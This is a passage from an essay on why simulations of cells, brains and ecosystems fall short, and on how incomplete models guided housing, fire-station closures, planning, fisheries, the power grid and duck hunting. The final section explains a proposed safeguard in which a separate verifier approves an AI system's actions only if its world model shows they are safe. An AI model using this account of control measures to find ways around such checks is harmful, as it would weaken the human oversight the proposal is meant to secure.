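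The best simulations of the worm now combine neurons, a body and surroundings, and reproduce basic behaviours such as crawling. The simulated neurons correspond to real ones, but many of their properties are still guesses. The experiments with light suggest that such a model will often wrongly predict the effects of interventions until measurements replace the guesses.

### Predictions from the fly's wiring

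In October 2024, an international consortium published a complete wiring map of the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu, who worked on the map, used it to build a simple model in which he could make chosen neurons fire. When he activated the neurons that sense sugar, the model predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. Real flies respond in the same way. Other researchers have since used the model to predict patterns of activity in taste, grooming and movement.

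These are predictions about interventions, and many were correct even though the model assumes a great deal about how neurons behave. It probably did well because the questions were about which neurons a strong signal reaches in the next moment, and that depends heavily on the wiring. A hungry fly's behavior over an afternoon depends on much more, including what it learned that morning, and a model with fixed connections cannot learn. Shiu himself calls the model extremely simplified.

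Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between simulating a brain, which means matching what it does, and emulating it, which means matching how it does it. They think neuroscientists are now collecting enough data to emulate the brains of flies and zebrafish larvae. Shiu, a co-author, owns shares in Eon Systems, a start-up whose representatives have described its virtual fly as an "upload" of a brain. Eon published no scientific paper to support this claim, so other researchers had little to check.

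### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) answered such claims by simulating an animal that could not exist. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly and trained the combination to walk.

The team made each connection's strength proportional to the number of contacts between the two neurons, and they used the chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. The fly's body had six legs, 42 motors to move them, and 148 sensors for the angles and motion of its joints and body. The team fed the sensor readings into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, so a neuron that detects smells in a real worm might receive a mixture of signals from the fly's leg joints.

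The researchers connected the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs through an artificial neural network. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. It was rewarded for moving the joints as real walking flies do. The training changed only this network, not the worm's brain or the random links from the sensors.

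The virtual fly walked very realistically, with the right joint movements and leg coordination. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more neurons to control its legs than a worm has in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model is scientifically meaningless and that people can learn nothing about either animal from it.

A little trigonometry shows how this could work. Suppose two neurons rise and fall in a steady rhythm, one as sin t and the other as cos t. A leg has to swing in the same rhythm but a sixth of a cycle earlier, as sin(t + 60°). The network can produce this by mixing the two signals:

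sin(t + 60°) = 0.50 sin t + 0.87 cos t

Other mixtures give every other timing, so two rhythmic neurons are enough to supply simple swings for all six legs. The neurons don't need to be involved in walking. In the virtual fly, they didn't even have to generate the rhythm, because the sensors sent them the rhythm of the moving legs.

Brunton and colleagues conclude from the experiment that reinforcement learning can fit complicated behaviour even when the biology in the model is wrong, and that a model made of two accurate halves is still meaningless if the connection between them is unrealistic. They remain optimistic about virtual animals, provided that researchers identify which neurons drive which muscles and test the models against experiments.

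Reviewers for the journal eLife accepted the basic point but wanted more evidence. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's brain, but they tested neither a random network nor a shuffled version of the worm's connections. A worm also moves rhythmically, so its wiring might have contributed something useful. One reviewer suspected that the result would be harder to repeat with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. These objections make the experiment less informative about worms, but they hardly affect the conclusion that realistic behaviour doesn't prove a model correct.

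The same reviewer asked how anyone would have noticed the problem if the model had contained a fly's brain and looked plausible. Researchers could silence the same neuron in the virtual fly and a real one, then compare how they stumble. A model that has only learned to imitate healthy walking probably wouldn't stumble the way the real fly does. The city's equation for water use failed this kind of test.

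### The missing oxygen of Biosphere 2

An ecosystem is harder to copy than an animal, but people can build a small one. On 26 September 1991, eight people shut themselves inside Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building of 1.27 hectares in Arizona. It contained a rainforest, a small ocean, a desert, a marsh and a farm. The crew planned to live for two years on the food, water and air produced inside.

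The air began with 20.9 per cent oxygen, the normal amount. Sixteen months later it had about 14.5 per cent, and breathing it was like breathing at an altitude of 4,000 metres. The crew had trouble sleeping and working, and in January 1993 the managers pumped in oxygen.

Microbes in the farm's rich soil were the obvious explanation for the oxygen loss, because they consume oxygen as they break down dead plants. But the carbon dioxide level was puzzling at first. These microbes give off about one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they use, so the 6.4-percentage-point fall in oxygen should have raised carbon dioxide by about 64,000 parts per million. It stayed below about 5,000, which left more than nine-tenths of the expected carbon dioxide missing.

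Jeffrey Severinghaus and Wallace Broecker, geochemists at Columbia University, and their colleagues found most of it in the walls. Fresh concrete contains calcium hydroxide, which reacts with carbon dioxide:

Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

Microbes had taken oxygen out of the air and released carbon dioxide, which the concrete then trapped as solid calcium carbonate. If the carbon dioxide had stayed in the air, plants could have turned some of it back into oxygen.

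Chemists already understood each of these reactions. The designers' model of the ecosystem was wrong because it treated the building as a container and left out its part in them. Most of the vertebrate species in Biosphere 2 also died out unexpectedly, as did all the pollinating insects, while a species of ant multiplied. Feedback from measuring the air helped the crew survive despite the inadequate model, but only because they could get more oxygen from outside.

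### Forecasts for lakes and plankton

Ecologists can make useful forecasts without a complete model. In 2023, teams in a challenge run by the Ecological Forecasting Initiative, a network of researchers, submitted more than 100,000 forecasts for seven American lakes, up to 30 days ahead. The organisers compared them with simple baselines, such as the usual value for that day of the year. Ten of the 29 models for water temperature did better than the baselines, as did 6 of the 15 models for dissolved oxygen, which fish need to breathe.

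Lakes follow the seasons closely, so a baseline forecast is hard to beat. The successful models also did best when conditions differed most from those of earlier years, which is when managers most need a forecast. But temperature and oxygen are among the easiest things to predict about a lake. The abundance of a particular species is harder to predict because it depends on the species' predators, its food, and the other species that eat the same food.

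Chaos limits some of these forecasts even under ideal conditions. Elisa Benincà and colleagues analysed plankton from the Baltic Sea that had lived in a laboratory tank for more than six years, with constant light and temperature. The species' numbers kept rising and falling by large amounts, and nobody could have predicted them more than 15 to 30 days ahead, which is only a little further than weather can be forecast.

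Some interventions in ecosystems are nevertheless easy to predict. In 1973 David Schindler's team divided a Canadian lake with a plastic curtain and added carbon and nitrogen to both halves, but phosphorus to only one. As Schindler expected, that half turned green with algae while the other stayed clear. He could predict this without a model of each species of alga because he needed to know only which nutrient was in shortest supply.

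Interventions in food webs are less predictable because their effects can offset one another. Suppose a government considers culling seals to protect hake. The seals would eat 2,000 fewer tonnes of hake a year, but also 1,500 fewer tonnes of another fish that eats young hake. If each tonne of that fish reduces the hake stock by 1 tonne a year, the cull leaves 500 tonnes more hake. If each tonne reduces it by 2 tonnes, the cull leaves 1,000 tonnes less. An ecologist who knew every species in the sea but not that number could not tell the government whether to cull. Peter Yodzis showed in 1988 that in models of real food webs, plausible uncertainty about how strongly species interact often leaves even the direction of an effect undecided.

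### Data, theory and computing power

The models fall short for different reasons, and faster computers would solve few of the problems.

| System | What is mainly missing | Is there enough computing power? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal bacterium | Data on what some genes do and how molecules interact | Yes |
| Human cells | Data on more kinds of cell, and a theory of why they respond differently | Yes for learned models, but not for tracking every molecule |
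| Worm | Measurements of living neurons | Yes |
| Fly | Measurements of living neurons, and of their links to muscles and senses | Yes |
| Ecosystem | Data on how species interact, and a theory of what to include | Yes, but more would not remove chaos |

The largest computing problem is simulating a human cell in the same way as the bacterium. A human cell 16 micrometres across is about 40 times as wide as the bacterium, so it has about 64,000 times the volume, and it takes roughly a day to divide instead of 105 minutes. If the work grows in proportion to volume and time, simulating one life cycle would take the same two processors about 15,000 years. A million processors that shared the work perfectly could do it in 11 days, which is expensive but imaginable. But nobody could supply the program with the right reactions and their speeds for all 20,000 genes.

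Computing power is even less of an obstacle for brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain of 70 million neurons would need at most 10¹⁶ operations a second, about a hundredth of what the fastest computers can do. Simulating a worm's brain would need a tiny fraction of that. The essay in Asterisk calls for recordings from thousands of worms in many situations, which machine learning could use to work out the properties of each neuron. AI can shorten the analysis and help choose the experiments, but researchers still have to wait about three days for a worm to grow up and a year between summers to study a lake.

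More data will not help much if researchers measure the wrong things. A reviewer of the worm-fly experiment pointed out that biologists generally don't know which quantities a brain model requires, or in how much detail, and doubted that adding detail would by itself produce understanding. Researchers needed to consider only one nutrient in the divided lake. The designers of Biosphere 2 tracked thousands of species but had no theory from which they could have predicted that the concrete would matter.

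## What happened when models guided cities, economies and fisheries

Governments began to use computer models of cities, economies and fish stocks in the 1960s, long before anyone could simulate a whole cell. People on all sides of the automation debate now cite the results. In most of the famous cases, officials used the computer only for advice, so the cases are better evidence about incomplete models and how officials use them than about computers that act alone.

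### Forrester's advice on housing

Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer from whom Meadows took the term "mental models", simulated 250 years of an imaginary city's history in *Urban Dynamics* (1969). He discussed real cities at length with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, but set most of the model's numbers by judgment instead of fitting them to records.

The model gives the city a fixed area of land and sorts its people into managers, skilled workers and the "underemployed", each with their own housing. As buildings age, homes for skilled workers decay into slums, and new businesses turn into declining ones that employ fewer people. Poor people move in when the city looks better than the place where they live. Bartelet's *Slum dynamics* lists five factors in their decision, including how easily they can get skilled work and how many cheap homes stand empty.

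When Forrester simulated a programme of low-cost housing, conditions in the city got worse, even for the poor. The city did much better if the authorities demolished 5 per cent of the slum housing each year and encouraged new businesses to use the land.

For example, suppose a city has 10,000 workers, 9,000 jobs and 5 hectares of empty land. A hectare of flats houses 200 workers, while a hectare of factories employs 100. If the city builds flats and 1,000 jobless people move in from elsewhere, unemployment rises from 10 to 18 per cent. If it builds factories and nobody moves in, unemployment falls to 5 per cent.

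Planners who think only about the housing shortage could easily miss this. But the result depends on who moves into the flats. If the flats go to families already living in overcrowded rooms in the city, unemployment stays at 10 per cent. If they go to newcomers who were already jobless, the country has no more unemployed people than before, and 1,000 of them have better homes. Forrester's model could not show this because it left out everything beyond the city limits. It also could not show where people went when the city demolished their homes.

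*How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved* quotes Jay Forrester's memories of presenting his work. He needed three to five hours to explain it, and city officials and black residents of inner cities grew more hostile the longer he talked. He thought they were hostile because the conclusion was so surprising. The residents may also have objected to his proposal to demolish their homes.

In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester argued more generally that government programmes often have the opposite of their intended effect because people don't understand how social systems change over time. This is a good reason to distrust intuition, but a programme based on his model could also backfire if the model left out something important.

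No city let the model set its housing policy. When Forrester's associates tried to adapt it to real places, they had to change it a great deal. In Marlborough, Massachusetts, they used no formal model and argued from the theory in words. For Palm Coast, Florida, then a community of 3,000, they substantially revised the model to plan for growth to 224,000 people over 80 years. *Urban Dynamics* was a useful source of ideas about land and migration, which is how Hillis thought scientists should use simple models. But it had passed none of the three tests of an adequate model for predicting what would happen in Boston or Detroit.

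### Lee's seven sins

Forrester's was one of many urban models of the time, and most of the others used far more data. In 1973 the planner Douglass Lee attacked large-scale urban modelling in an article called "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", which listed seven "sins". The models were designed to do too much at once, yet their results were too coarse to help with decisions. They needed enormous amounts of data, and their equations often behaved differently from how the modellers thought they did. They had so many interacting parts that nobody could trace an error, the computing introduced errors of its own, and they cost too much. San Francisco, for example, spent $500,000 on a model and then effectively abandoned it because it was so expensive to use.

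Lee wanted modellers to start with a particular problem, build the simplest model that would help, and make it easy for others to inspect. *Large-Scale Urban Modeling* (1979) defended the correct use of Forrester's method, but agreed that urban models are useful when they cover only one sector of a city. A later commentary, *Forty years after Lee's Requiem* (2014), still asked whether modellers had got beyond the seven sins.

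### Fire stations in New York

The best-known fire model of the 1970s met most of Lee's requirements. It covered one service, cost little, and had a main equation that fits on one line.

Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms in New York City rose from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while the number of firefighters hardly changed. The city hired the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had worked mainly for the Air Force. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, give the modellers' side of the story, and Kolesar was one of the modellers. The team rode to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up the department's punch cards. They built a detailed simulation, but found that a much simpler rule could answer the biggest question, which was how many fire companies each part of the city needed:

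average distance to a fire = constant × √(area ÷ companies available)

Suppose an area has ten fire companies. On a quiet night, one is out at a fire and nine are available. If the city closes a company, eight are available, and the average distance grows by a factor of √(9/8), or 6 per cent. On a busy evening, six companies are out, so closing one leaves three available instead of four, and the average distance grows by 15 per cent.

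The results therefore depend on how many fire companies the model treats as busy. Wallace and Wallace (2017), two epidemiologists who became the models' leading critics, object in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* that the team used the average number of busy companies, even for peak times, and never the number from the worst evening on record. They also say the team assumed two engines went to each alarm when the standard was three, which would make companies look less busy than they were.

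To decide where to cut, the analysts sorted neighbourhoods into seven classes by building type and hazard, and compared response times within each class. An area with faster responses than similar areas could lose a fire company. From 1975 a second model was used to select which firehouse to close. It removed each firehouse in turn from a computerised map and calculated which closure would lengthen average travel time the least.

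This procedure worked against places like the South Bronx. The fire department had put many companies close together there because there were so many fires, but firehouses that are close together look redundant when judged by travel time. New Politics' *The Fires Next Time*, a review of the journalist Joe Flood's book *The Fires*, argues that an honest comparison would have pointed to quiet companies in well-off parts of Queens and Staten Island. But the fire chief, John O'Hagan, had the modellers compare companies in poor areas only with one another. If Flood is right, the most damaging assumption came from the fire department rather than the modellers.

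The models also measured only the travel time from the firehouse to the alarm box, although firefighters might need another two to ten minutes to get water onto a burning tenement. The team knew that travel time was a stand-in for deaths and damage. Carter and Ignall discussed the problem at the start of the project in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (1970). The Wallaces quote a later memo in which Ignall proposed using records of property damage to find out what a minute of response time was worth, but the city kept closing fire companies without that information.

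The critics also doubt the timings. According to the Wallaces, the team timed 2,000 trips by 15 vehicles, 11 of them in Lower Manhattan and none of them fire engines. Firefighters later told Flood that they had not taken the stopwatches seriously. Evanometrica's *What the New York City Fire Epidemic Can Teach Today's Analysts* (2015), by an analyst who trained at RAND, repeats their explanation that some thought slow times would bring more resources and others feared being punished for slow ones. Green and Kolesar admit that a few stopwatches hit the firehouse walls, but they report that analysts in other cities confirmed the equation for travel time. The equation was probably about right, and the larger weakness was that nobody had connected travel time to the damage fires cause.

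The city closed six companies and moved seven in 1972. Two years later it was in a severe budget crisis, and the mayor's office asked for more closures. By 1978 the department had closed 24 locations. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) acknowledges that recent changes "were based partially on this analysis". Residents and the firefighters' union, who had no mathematicians of their own, sued and lost, partly because the models let the city show the judges a rigorous analysis.

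Wolfe replies in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, a rebuttal from O'Hagan's family, that RAND was not present when officials made the decisions. She adds that the number of fire companies fell by only 7 per cent in the crisis, while the department's workforce fell by 19 per cent. New York would certainly have cut something without the models. But Evanometrica wonders whether the fire service lost more than it should have because it had a model that predicted painless cuts, while other departments had none.

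### What burned the Bronx

Between 1970 and 1981 the Bronx lost about 100,000 homes, a fifth of its housing, to fire and abandonment. The Wallaces blame the fire-service cuts for setting off the epidemic. In *Born in Flames* (2025), the historian Bench Ansfield blames landlords. A federal programme had made fire insurance available in poor neighbourhoods but allowed owners to insure buildings for far more than they were worth. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* describes a landlord who bought a building for $5,000 and insured it for $250,000. It also cites a study suggesting that these plans led to 13,000 extra fires in New York state in one year.

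Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx* offers the best evidence for Ansfield's explanation. Public housing in the borough hardly burned, although the same fire service protected it. Concrete towers may burn less easily than old tenements, but thousands of apartments that the city took over from landlords who owed taxes also escaped, and slow fire engines cannot explain why those buildings were safe. Arson attacks also fell after 1977, when, according to Dissent's *The Bronx Still Burns*, the state let cities deduct unpaid taxes from insurance payments and insurers began to check properties more carefully.

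Flood thinks arson caused only a minority of the fires, but the records don't establish how large a minority. Ansfield counts 13,752 verified arsons in buildings in 1976, about a quarter of the 56,810 building fires that Wolfe lists for that year. But Wolfe cites a fire chief who put the confirmed cases at no more than 4,600 a year. The city had cut its fire marshals, who investigated suspicious fires, to 35.

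Wolfe adds that deaths per thousand building fires fell from 6.1 in 1958–71 to 5.4 in 1972–78. Cuts that made each fire deadlier would be expected to raise this rate. The rate would not include any harm from fires that spread to other buildings because too few companies came, which the Wallaces say happened. The closures probably made some fires worse, but landlords and insurance explain more of the destruction.

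Tenants in Boston had more success with their own model. Ansfield's *Fighting Fire* describes how residents of the Fenway neighbourhood, after a fire killed a four-year-old, traced who owned the burned buildings and how much the buildings were insured for. An economics graduate among them used this research to write a program that predicted which buildings would burn, based on facts such as how often a building had changed hands and how many mortgages it had. Their work helped expose an arson ring of 33 people, including the city's chief fire marshal. By 1979 federal agencies were paying the group to train others. The group's model was no more complete than RAND's, but its builders lived in the buildings and wanted to know who profited from the fires.

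RAND's researchers also produced programs that worked well. When a large fire drew several companies away from a neighbourhood, one program suggested which other companies should move in to cover it. The fire department used it many times a day when alarms were at their peak.

A second program, for allocating police cars, became inaccurate and was later corrected. It treated each call as needing one car, but over 30 per cent of calls in New York needed more. A rough adjustment was good enough while the police had plenty of cars. After the city reduced the force in the late 1970s, people waited much longer than the program predicted. The department noticed and commissioned a revision from Kolesar, and Green supplied a model in which a call could require several cars. Supporters of acting on incomplete models hope for this kind of correction. The police could make it because they could compare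 predicted and actual delays, whereas nobody could trace a burned-out block to the closure of one firehouse.

### Daily figures from Chile's factories

After Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970, his government took over hundreds of companies but had too few people who knew how to run them. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official at the state development corporation, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design Project Cybersyn, a system for coordinating the companies.

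Beer's team picked about a dozen figures for each factory, such as output, stocks of raw materials, energy use and absences. Factories were to send these figures daily by telex, a network of machines that transmit typed messages. A computer in Santiago then compared each figure with its usual range.

The program had to distinguish lasting changes from one-day fluctuations. Suppose a cement works normally produces 100 tonnes a day, give or take 5, and today it reports 88. If tomorrow's figure is 101, today's drop was probably a one-off, but if it is 87, something has broken. Figures of 96, 92 and 88 on successive days suggest a gradual decline, which a manager might not notice until it had gone much further. The program used probability theory to calculate which of these patterns best fitted the latest figures.

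An alert went first to the factory, which had a fixed time to solve the problem. If the factory failed, the alert went up to the committee for that branch of industry, and eventually to the development corporation. This partly answered Hayek, because officials in Santiago did not need to know why a kiln had stopped as long as somebody at the cement works did. But the factory's freedom depended on the time limit. A government that set that limit to zero could have used the same equipment to supervise every manager in the country.

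The network's most famous success had little to do with the model. In October 1972 lorry owners went on strike against the government, joined by many shopkeepers and professionals. Officials used the telex machines to find out which roads were open, where supplies were running short and which lorries were still available. Exchanging about 2,000 messages a day, they kept essential goods moving with a small fraction of the usual transport. The strike ended in November, after Allende brought military officers into the Cabinet. The telex network had helped the government hold out, but people wrote and read the messages, which would have been nearly as useful without the statistical program.

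Much of the rest remained unfinished. By May 1973 about 27 per cent of the nationalised companies, which earned more than half of the sector's revenue, had joined the system to some degree. Figures often arrived too late to be useful. The futuristic control room that appears in nearly every account of the project was a prototype, and nobody ever ran the economy from it. A simulator of the whole economy never got beyond experiments. The daily figures also left out the black market, the shortage of foreign credit and the hostility of the government's opponents, which were among Chile's worst problems. The military overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and the project ended.

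Cybersyn is therefore weak evidence for or against planning by computer. But it shows that a poor country could connect many of its factories in under two years with old telex machines and a single computer.

### The network that Soviet ministries blocked

OGAS, the Soviet planning network, made even less progress. In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other large cities and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. He calculated that if planners kept working on paper, their bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980.

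On 1 October 1970 the Soviet leadership refused to fund the full project. The network would have come under the Central Statistical Administration, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw it as a threat to his own ministry. A Party congress the next year approved only additional local systems, which left each ministry in control of its own data. The army had similarly objected to an earlier network in 1959 because it would have had to share information with civilian planners.

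The failure of OGAS is evidence about politics, because a system that reveals what every ministry is doing takes power from the people who have to approve it. The failure cannot show whether the necessary calculations were possible or whether the data would have been good enough, since nobody ran the Soviet economy through OGAS. The United Arab Emirates may face less political resistance because its prime minister backs the plan, but ministers he judges on speed have little reason to report bad news.

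### The collapse of northern cod

Canada based its catch limits for northern cod off Newfoundland directly on estimates from a model. After the country took control of the waters up to 200 miles from its coast in 1977, its scientists estimated the size of the stock each year, and the government aimed to let boats take a little under a fifth of it. A rule like this can work even if scientists are wrong about how fast fish breed, as the bay with the wrong growth rate showed, but not if they greatly overestimate how many fish there are.

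The scientists worked out past cod stocks from the ages of the fish that boats had landed. To estimate the current stock, they also needed to know how easy cod were to catch. Their two sources for this were a research ship that trawled at randomly chosen places and the catch rates of commercial trawlers. The commercial trawlers' figures looked more encouraging.

*Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* helps to explain why. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of research tows that caught less than 100 kilograms of cod rose from 76 to 97 per cent, while the share that caught 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 per cent. But tows through dense shoals, which caught more than 500 kilograms, still made up about 1.5 per cent of the total until 1992, when those shoals disappeared too.

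Suppose a typical tow brings in 20 kilograms where fish are sparse, 250 where they are moderately dense and 1,000 in a dense shoal. The average research tow then falls from about 85 kilograms to 39, a drop of 54 per cent. A skipper with good sonar who fishes only the dense shoals still gets 1,000 kilograms per tow. If scientists average the two trends, they will conclude that the stock has fallen by 27 per cent when it has really fallen by 54, and their estimate of its size will be nearly 60 per cent too high.

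Inshore fishermen had less equipment but noticed the decline first. They set traps and nets near the coast and could not chase the shoals, and from the mid-1980s they complained that cod were getting scarcer and smaller. This is consistent with Hayek's and Scott's arguments about local knowledge.

In 1989 the scientists realised that their estimates had been far too high and advised the government to cut the quota by more than half, to 125,000 tonnes. The government set it at 235,000 tonnes, then closed the fishery on 2 July 1992. The closure put about 30,000 people in the province out of work, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*.

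Brubaker (2000), in *Unnatural Disaster*, blames politicians for using the fishery to provide jobs and benefits. She advocates taking control away from government, but the 1989 quota supports her argument. Chisholm, in *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse*, adds that the weak science helped the federal government by making existing policy look legitimate. New York's fire models had similarly helped the city in court.

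Before 1989 ministers relied on misleading estimates, and afterwards they disregarded better ones. A computer that set the quota by a fixed rule would also have used the misleading estimates, but it would have followed the better ones. It might have been too late to save the stock by the time the estimates improved, and the computer's decision would have put thousands of people out of work with no decision-maker who had to face them.

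Some scientists blame the environment as well. Rose (2000) describes their debate with those who blame fishing as polarised. One theory was that too few young cod had survived to replace those caught. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman tested this on six Canadian cod populations in *Why do fish stocks collapse?* and found no decline in the number of young that survived. Their data would almost certainly have revealed an overall drop of 20 per cent. That makes overfishing the more likely main cause, though it does not rule out cold water or a shortage of food for adult fish.

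Managers eventually learned of their mistake from feedback, but correcting it took 32 years, and the commercial fishery stayed closed until 2024. The year before it reopened, scientists revised their model and lowered the level below which they considered the stock critical, so part of the apparent recovery came from the revision.

### Computers that run the electricity grid

Famous cases like these give a misleading idea of how often models fail. Suppose governments make 1,000 decisions with the help of models, and 50 turn out badly. If journalists and historians write about half of the failures but only 10 of the 950 successes, a reader will find 25 failures among 35 cases and conclude that models fail about 70 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. Modellers' accounts of their own prize-winning work, such as Green and Kolesar's, have the opposite bias.

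Electricity supply is a successful example of automated decision-making. Every few seconds, computers at the control centres of large grids instruct power stations to produce slightly more or slightly less, without a person approving each instruction. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, serves more than 65 million people in this way. Every five minutes, its computers also calculate new instructions and prices, which are binding across the whole region.

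The basic method is to use the cheapest power first. Suppose a region needs 900 megawatts. One station can supply 500 at $20 a megawatt-hour, another 300 at $35, and a third 400 at $60. The computer runs the first two at full power and takes 100 megawatts from the third. If demand falls to 750, it switches off the third and reduces the second to 250. Real programs also have to allow for the capacity of each power line, the time stations need to start up, and the possibility of any one line or station suddenly failing.

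Grid operators have several advantages that New York's fire chief and Canada's fisheries minister lacked. Their immediate aim is to match supply to demand at the lowest cost without overloading the lines. That aim is measurable, and almost nobody disputes it. Operators also get feedback within seconds. When people use more power than the stations produce, generators across the grid slow down slightly, and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 60 cycles a second. A controller can respond to that drop without data on each customer's use.

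Well-understood physics also helps the operators catch bad data. Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a substation, and the meters on its two outgoing lines read 60 and 30. Electricity cannot accumulate there, so at least one meter must be wrong, and readings from neighbouring substations usually show which. Nobody had an equation that could detect a firefighter's false stopwatch reading, or show from the trawlers' catches alone that half the cod had gone.

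The operator has to forecast only total demand, which follows the weather and the time of day. If the forecast is wrong, reserve stations make up the difference within minutes.

The system can still fail when its information about the grid is wrong. On 14 August 2003, alarm software at a company in Ohio stopped working without alerting anyone, and the program that a regional operator used to monitor the grid had out-of-date information about a power line. Operators didn't realise that they were losing one line after another until it was too late to prevent the blackout. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, though most had it back within two days.

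The computers also do not make slower decisions, such as where to build a new power line or how much customers should pay to reduce pollution.

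## Ways to automate in stages while understanding is incomplete

Since 1995, the United States has partly automated how it sets duck hunting rules. Each year a computer program calculates the best season length and daily limit per hunter, federal wildlife officials decide what the rules will be, and crews count the ducks the following spring.

### Rival models of ducks

When the system began, biologists disagreed about the basic effect of hunting on duck numbers. Shooting a million ducks might leave a million fewer in spring, or more of the remaining ducks might survive the winter because they had less competition, making up for the loss. The agency had to set a hunting season every year and could not wait for the answer, so it adopted a form of adaptive management in which managers act on several models at once and give more weight over time to those that predict well.

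According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), the method needs a short menu of possible seasons, a set of population models, a weight for each model and a stated goal. For mallards, the goal is the largest total harvest over the long run, which nobody can reach by wiping out the ducks. The yearly procedure has four steps:

1. The program finds the best season for the current number of ducks, the state of their habitat and the current weights.
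2. Officials choose a season, and each model predicts the next spring's population.
3. Survey crews count the ducks.
4. Models that came close to the count gain weight, the others lose it, and the cycle starts again.

The agency's rules for 2001 rested on four mallard models, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2001), but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that in model A hunting deaths add to natural deaths, while in model B the survivors largely make up for them. Both start with a weight of 0.5. If counts typically differ from a correct prediction by 0.5 million ducks, each new weight is proportional to

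old weight × exp(−(count − prediction)² / (2 × 0.5²))

with all numbers in millions. The program then divides the results by their total so that the weights add up to 1.

The weights affect the choice of season. Suppose a liberal season would yield 0.8 million ducks a year in the long run if A is right and 1.2 million if B is right, while a moderate season would yield 0.9 million if A is right and 1.0 million if B is right. With equal weights, the liberal season has the higher expected yield, 1.0 million against 0.95 million. Once A's weight passes two-thirds, the moderate season has the higher expected yield.

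| Spring | A predicts | B predicts | Count | Weight of A afterwards | Weight of B afterwards | Best season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | Liberal |
| First | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 0.77 | 0.23 | Moderate |
| Second | 6.8 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.64 | 0.36 | Liberal |

The managers change course twice, although nobody has settled the biological argument. But the method can only compare the models on its list. Suppose a drought that neither model includes cuts the first count to 5.5 million. Model A is wrong by 1.5 million and model B by 2.5 million, so the formula gives A a weight of more than 99.9 per cent. A careless manager would conclude that hunting explains the decline.

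The real system has run for three decades. For the 2025 season, the agency's program used a count of 6.61 million mallards in the middle of the continent to recommend liberal rules across the country, with a predicted harvest of about 11 per cent of the adult males. Some species have declined since then. The website HuntingLife reports that blue-winged teal fell by 11 per cent in 2026, to 3.9 million, but that the agency will probably recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28. Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group with many hunters among its members, reports that hunting is still sustainable according to the models, and that scientists blame drought and the loss of wetlands for the declines.

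They may well be right, but the system is not good at testing whether they are. If the program recommends a liberal season year after year, the agency learns little about what a restrictive season would do, just as the water department learned nothing about hot weeks without an appeal. The agency could learn faster by varying the seasons on purpose, though hunters would lose some shooting.

The agency has also switched to a single model for these mallards, and it updates the model's estimates of survival and breeding every year. It still uses weights for some other ducks. Officials set some of the rules themselves. In 2003 regional councils of state wildlife officials persuaded the agency to rule out closed seasons whenever there were at least 5.5 million mallards. When the agency later stopped counting Alaska's birds in that total, it first lowered the threshold to 5.25 million. Simulations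 then showed 70 per cent more closed seasons in the middle of the country, so it chose 4.75 million instead.

Adaptive management needs a population count that doesn't depend on the models. When the pandemic stopped the surveys in 2020 and 2021, the agency used the models' predictions instead, which could not reveal a mistake in the models. Adaptive management also needs countries to cooperate when animals cross borders. The United States and Canada use a formula designed to divide the permitted black duck harvest equally. A rule made by one country alone could fail because of the harvest the other allowed.

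In June 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) issued a rule to simplify the paperwork for opening the hunting season. Until then the agency had published at least four documents a year, and it finished on average only seven days before hunting began. Under the new rule, which was due to take effect in August unless it met serious objections, the agency still applies new data every year but issues a memorandum only every three years, or sooner if its decision procedure requires a change. This saves work without changing the biology, but it also gives people outside the agency fewer chances to question the result. Decision support can drift towards automation in this way.

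### A checker between the computer and the world

Adaptive management corrects mistakes after they happen, which is too late if the mistake is a catastrophe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking catastrophic actions beforehand. However capable or opaque an AI system is, it would be allowed to act only if a separate program, the verifier, shows that the risk of harm stays below a limit. The verifier needs a "world model", which describes what the AI's actions would do, and a "safety specification", which defines acceptable results.

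Suppose the city's reservoir holds 1,000 million litres, and the specification is that it must never fall below 400 million. The world model assumes only that residents use at most 140 million litres a day and that rivers bring in at least 20 million. It contains no forecast of what residents will do. The computer proposes five days without a watering ban. In the worst case the reservoir loses 120 million litres a day and ends at exactly 400 million, so the verifier approves five days but would reject six.

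If the modellers know less about residents and can promise only that use will stay below 170 million, the verifier rejects five days but approves four. The verifier can therefore still give a guarantee when the modellers know less, but it permits fewer actions. Dalrymple and his co-authors recommend this approach for human behaviour, because they doubt that anyone can model it both accurately and understandably. The verifier must then check the plan against every behaviour the model allows.

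The world model itself may be wrong. If the chance of a relevant error is at most ε per step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

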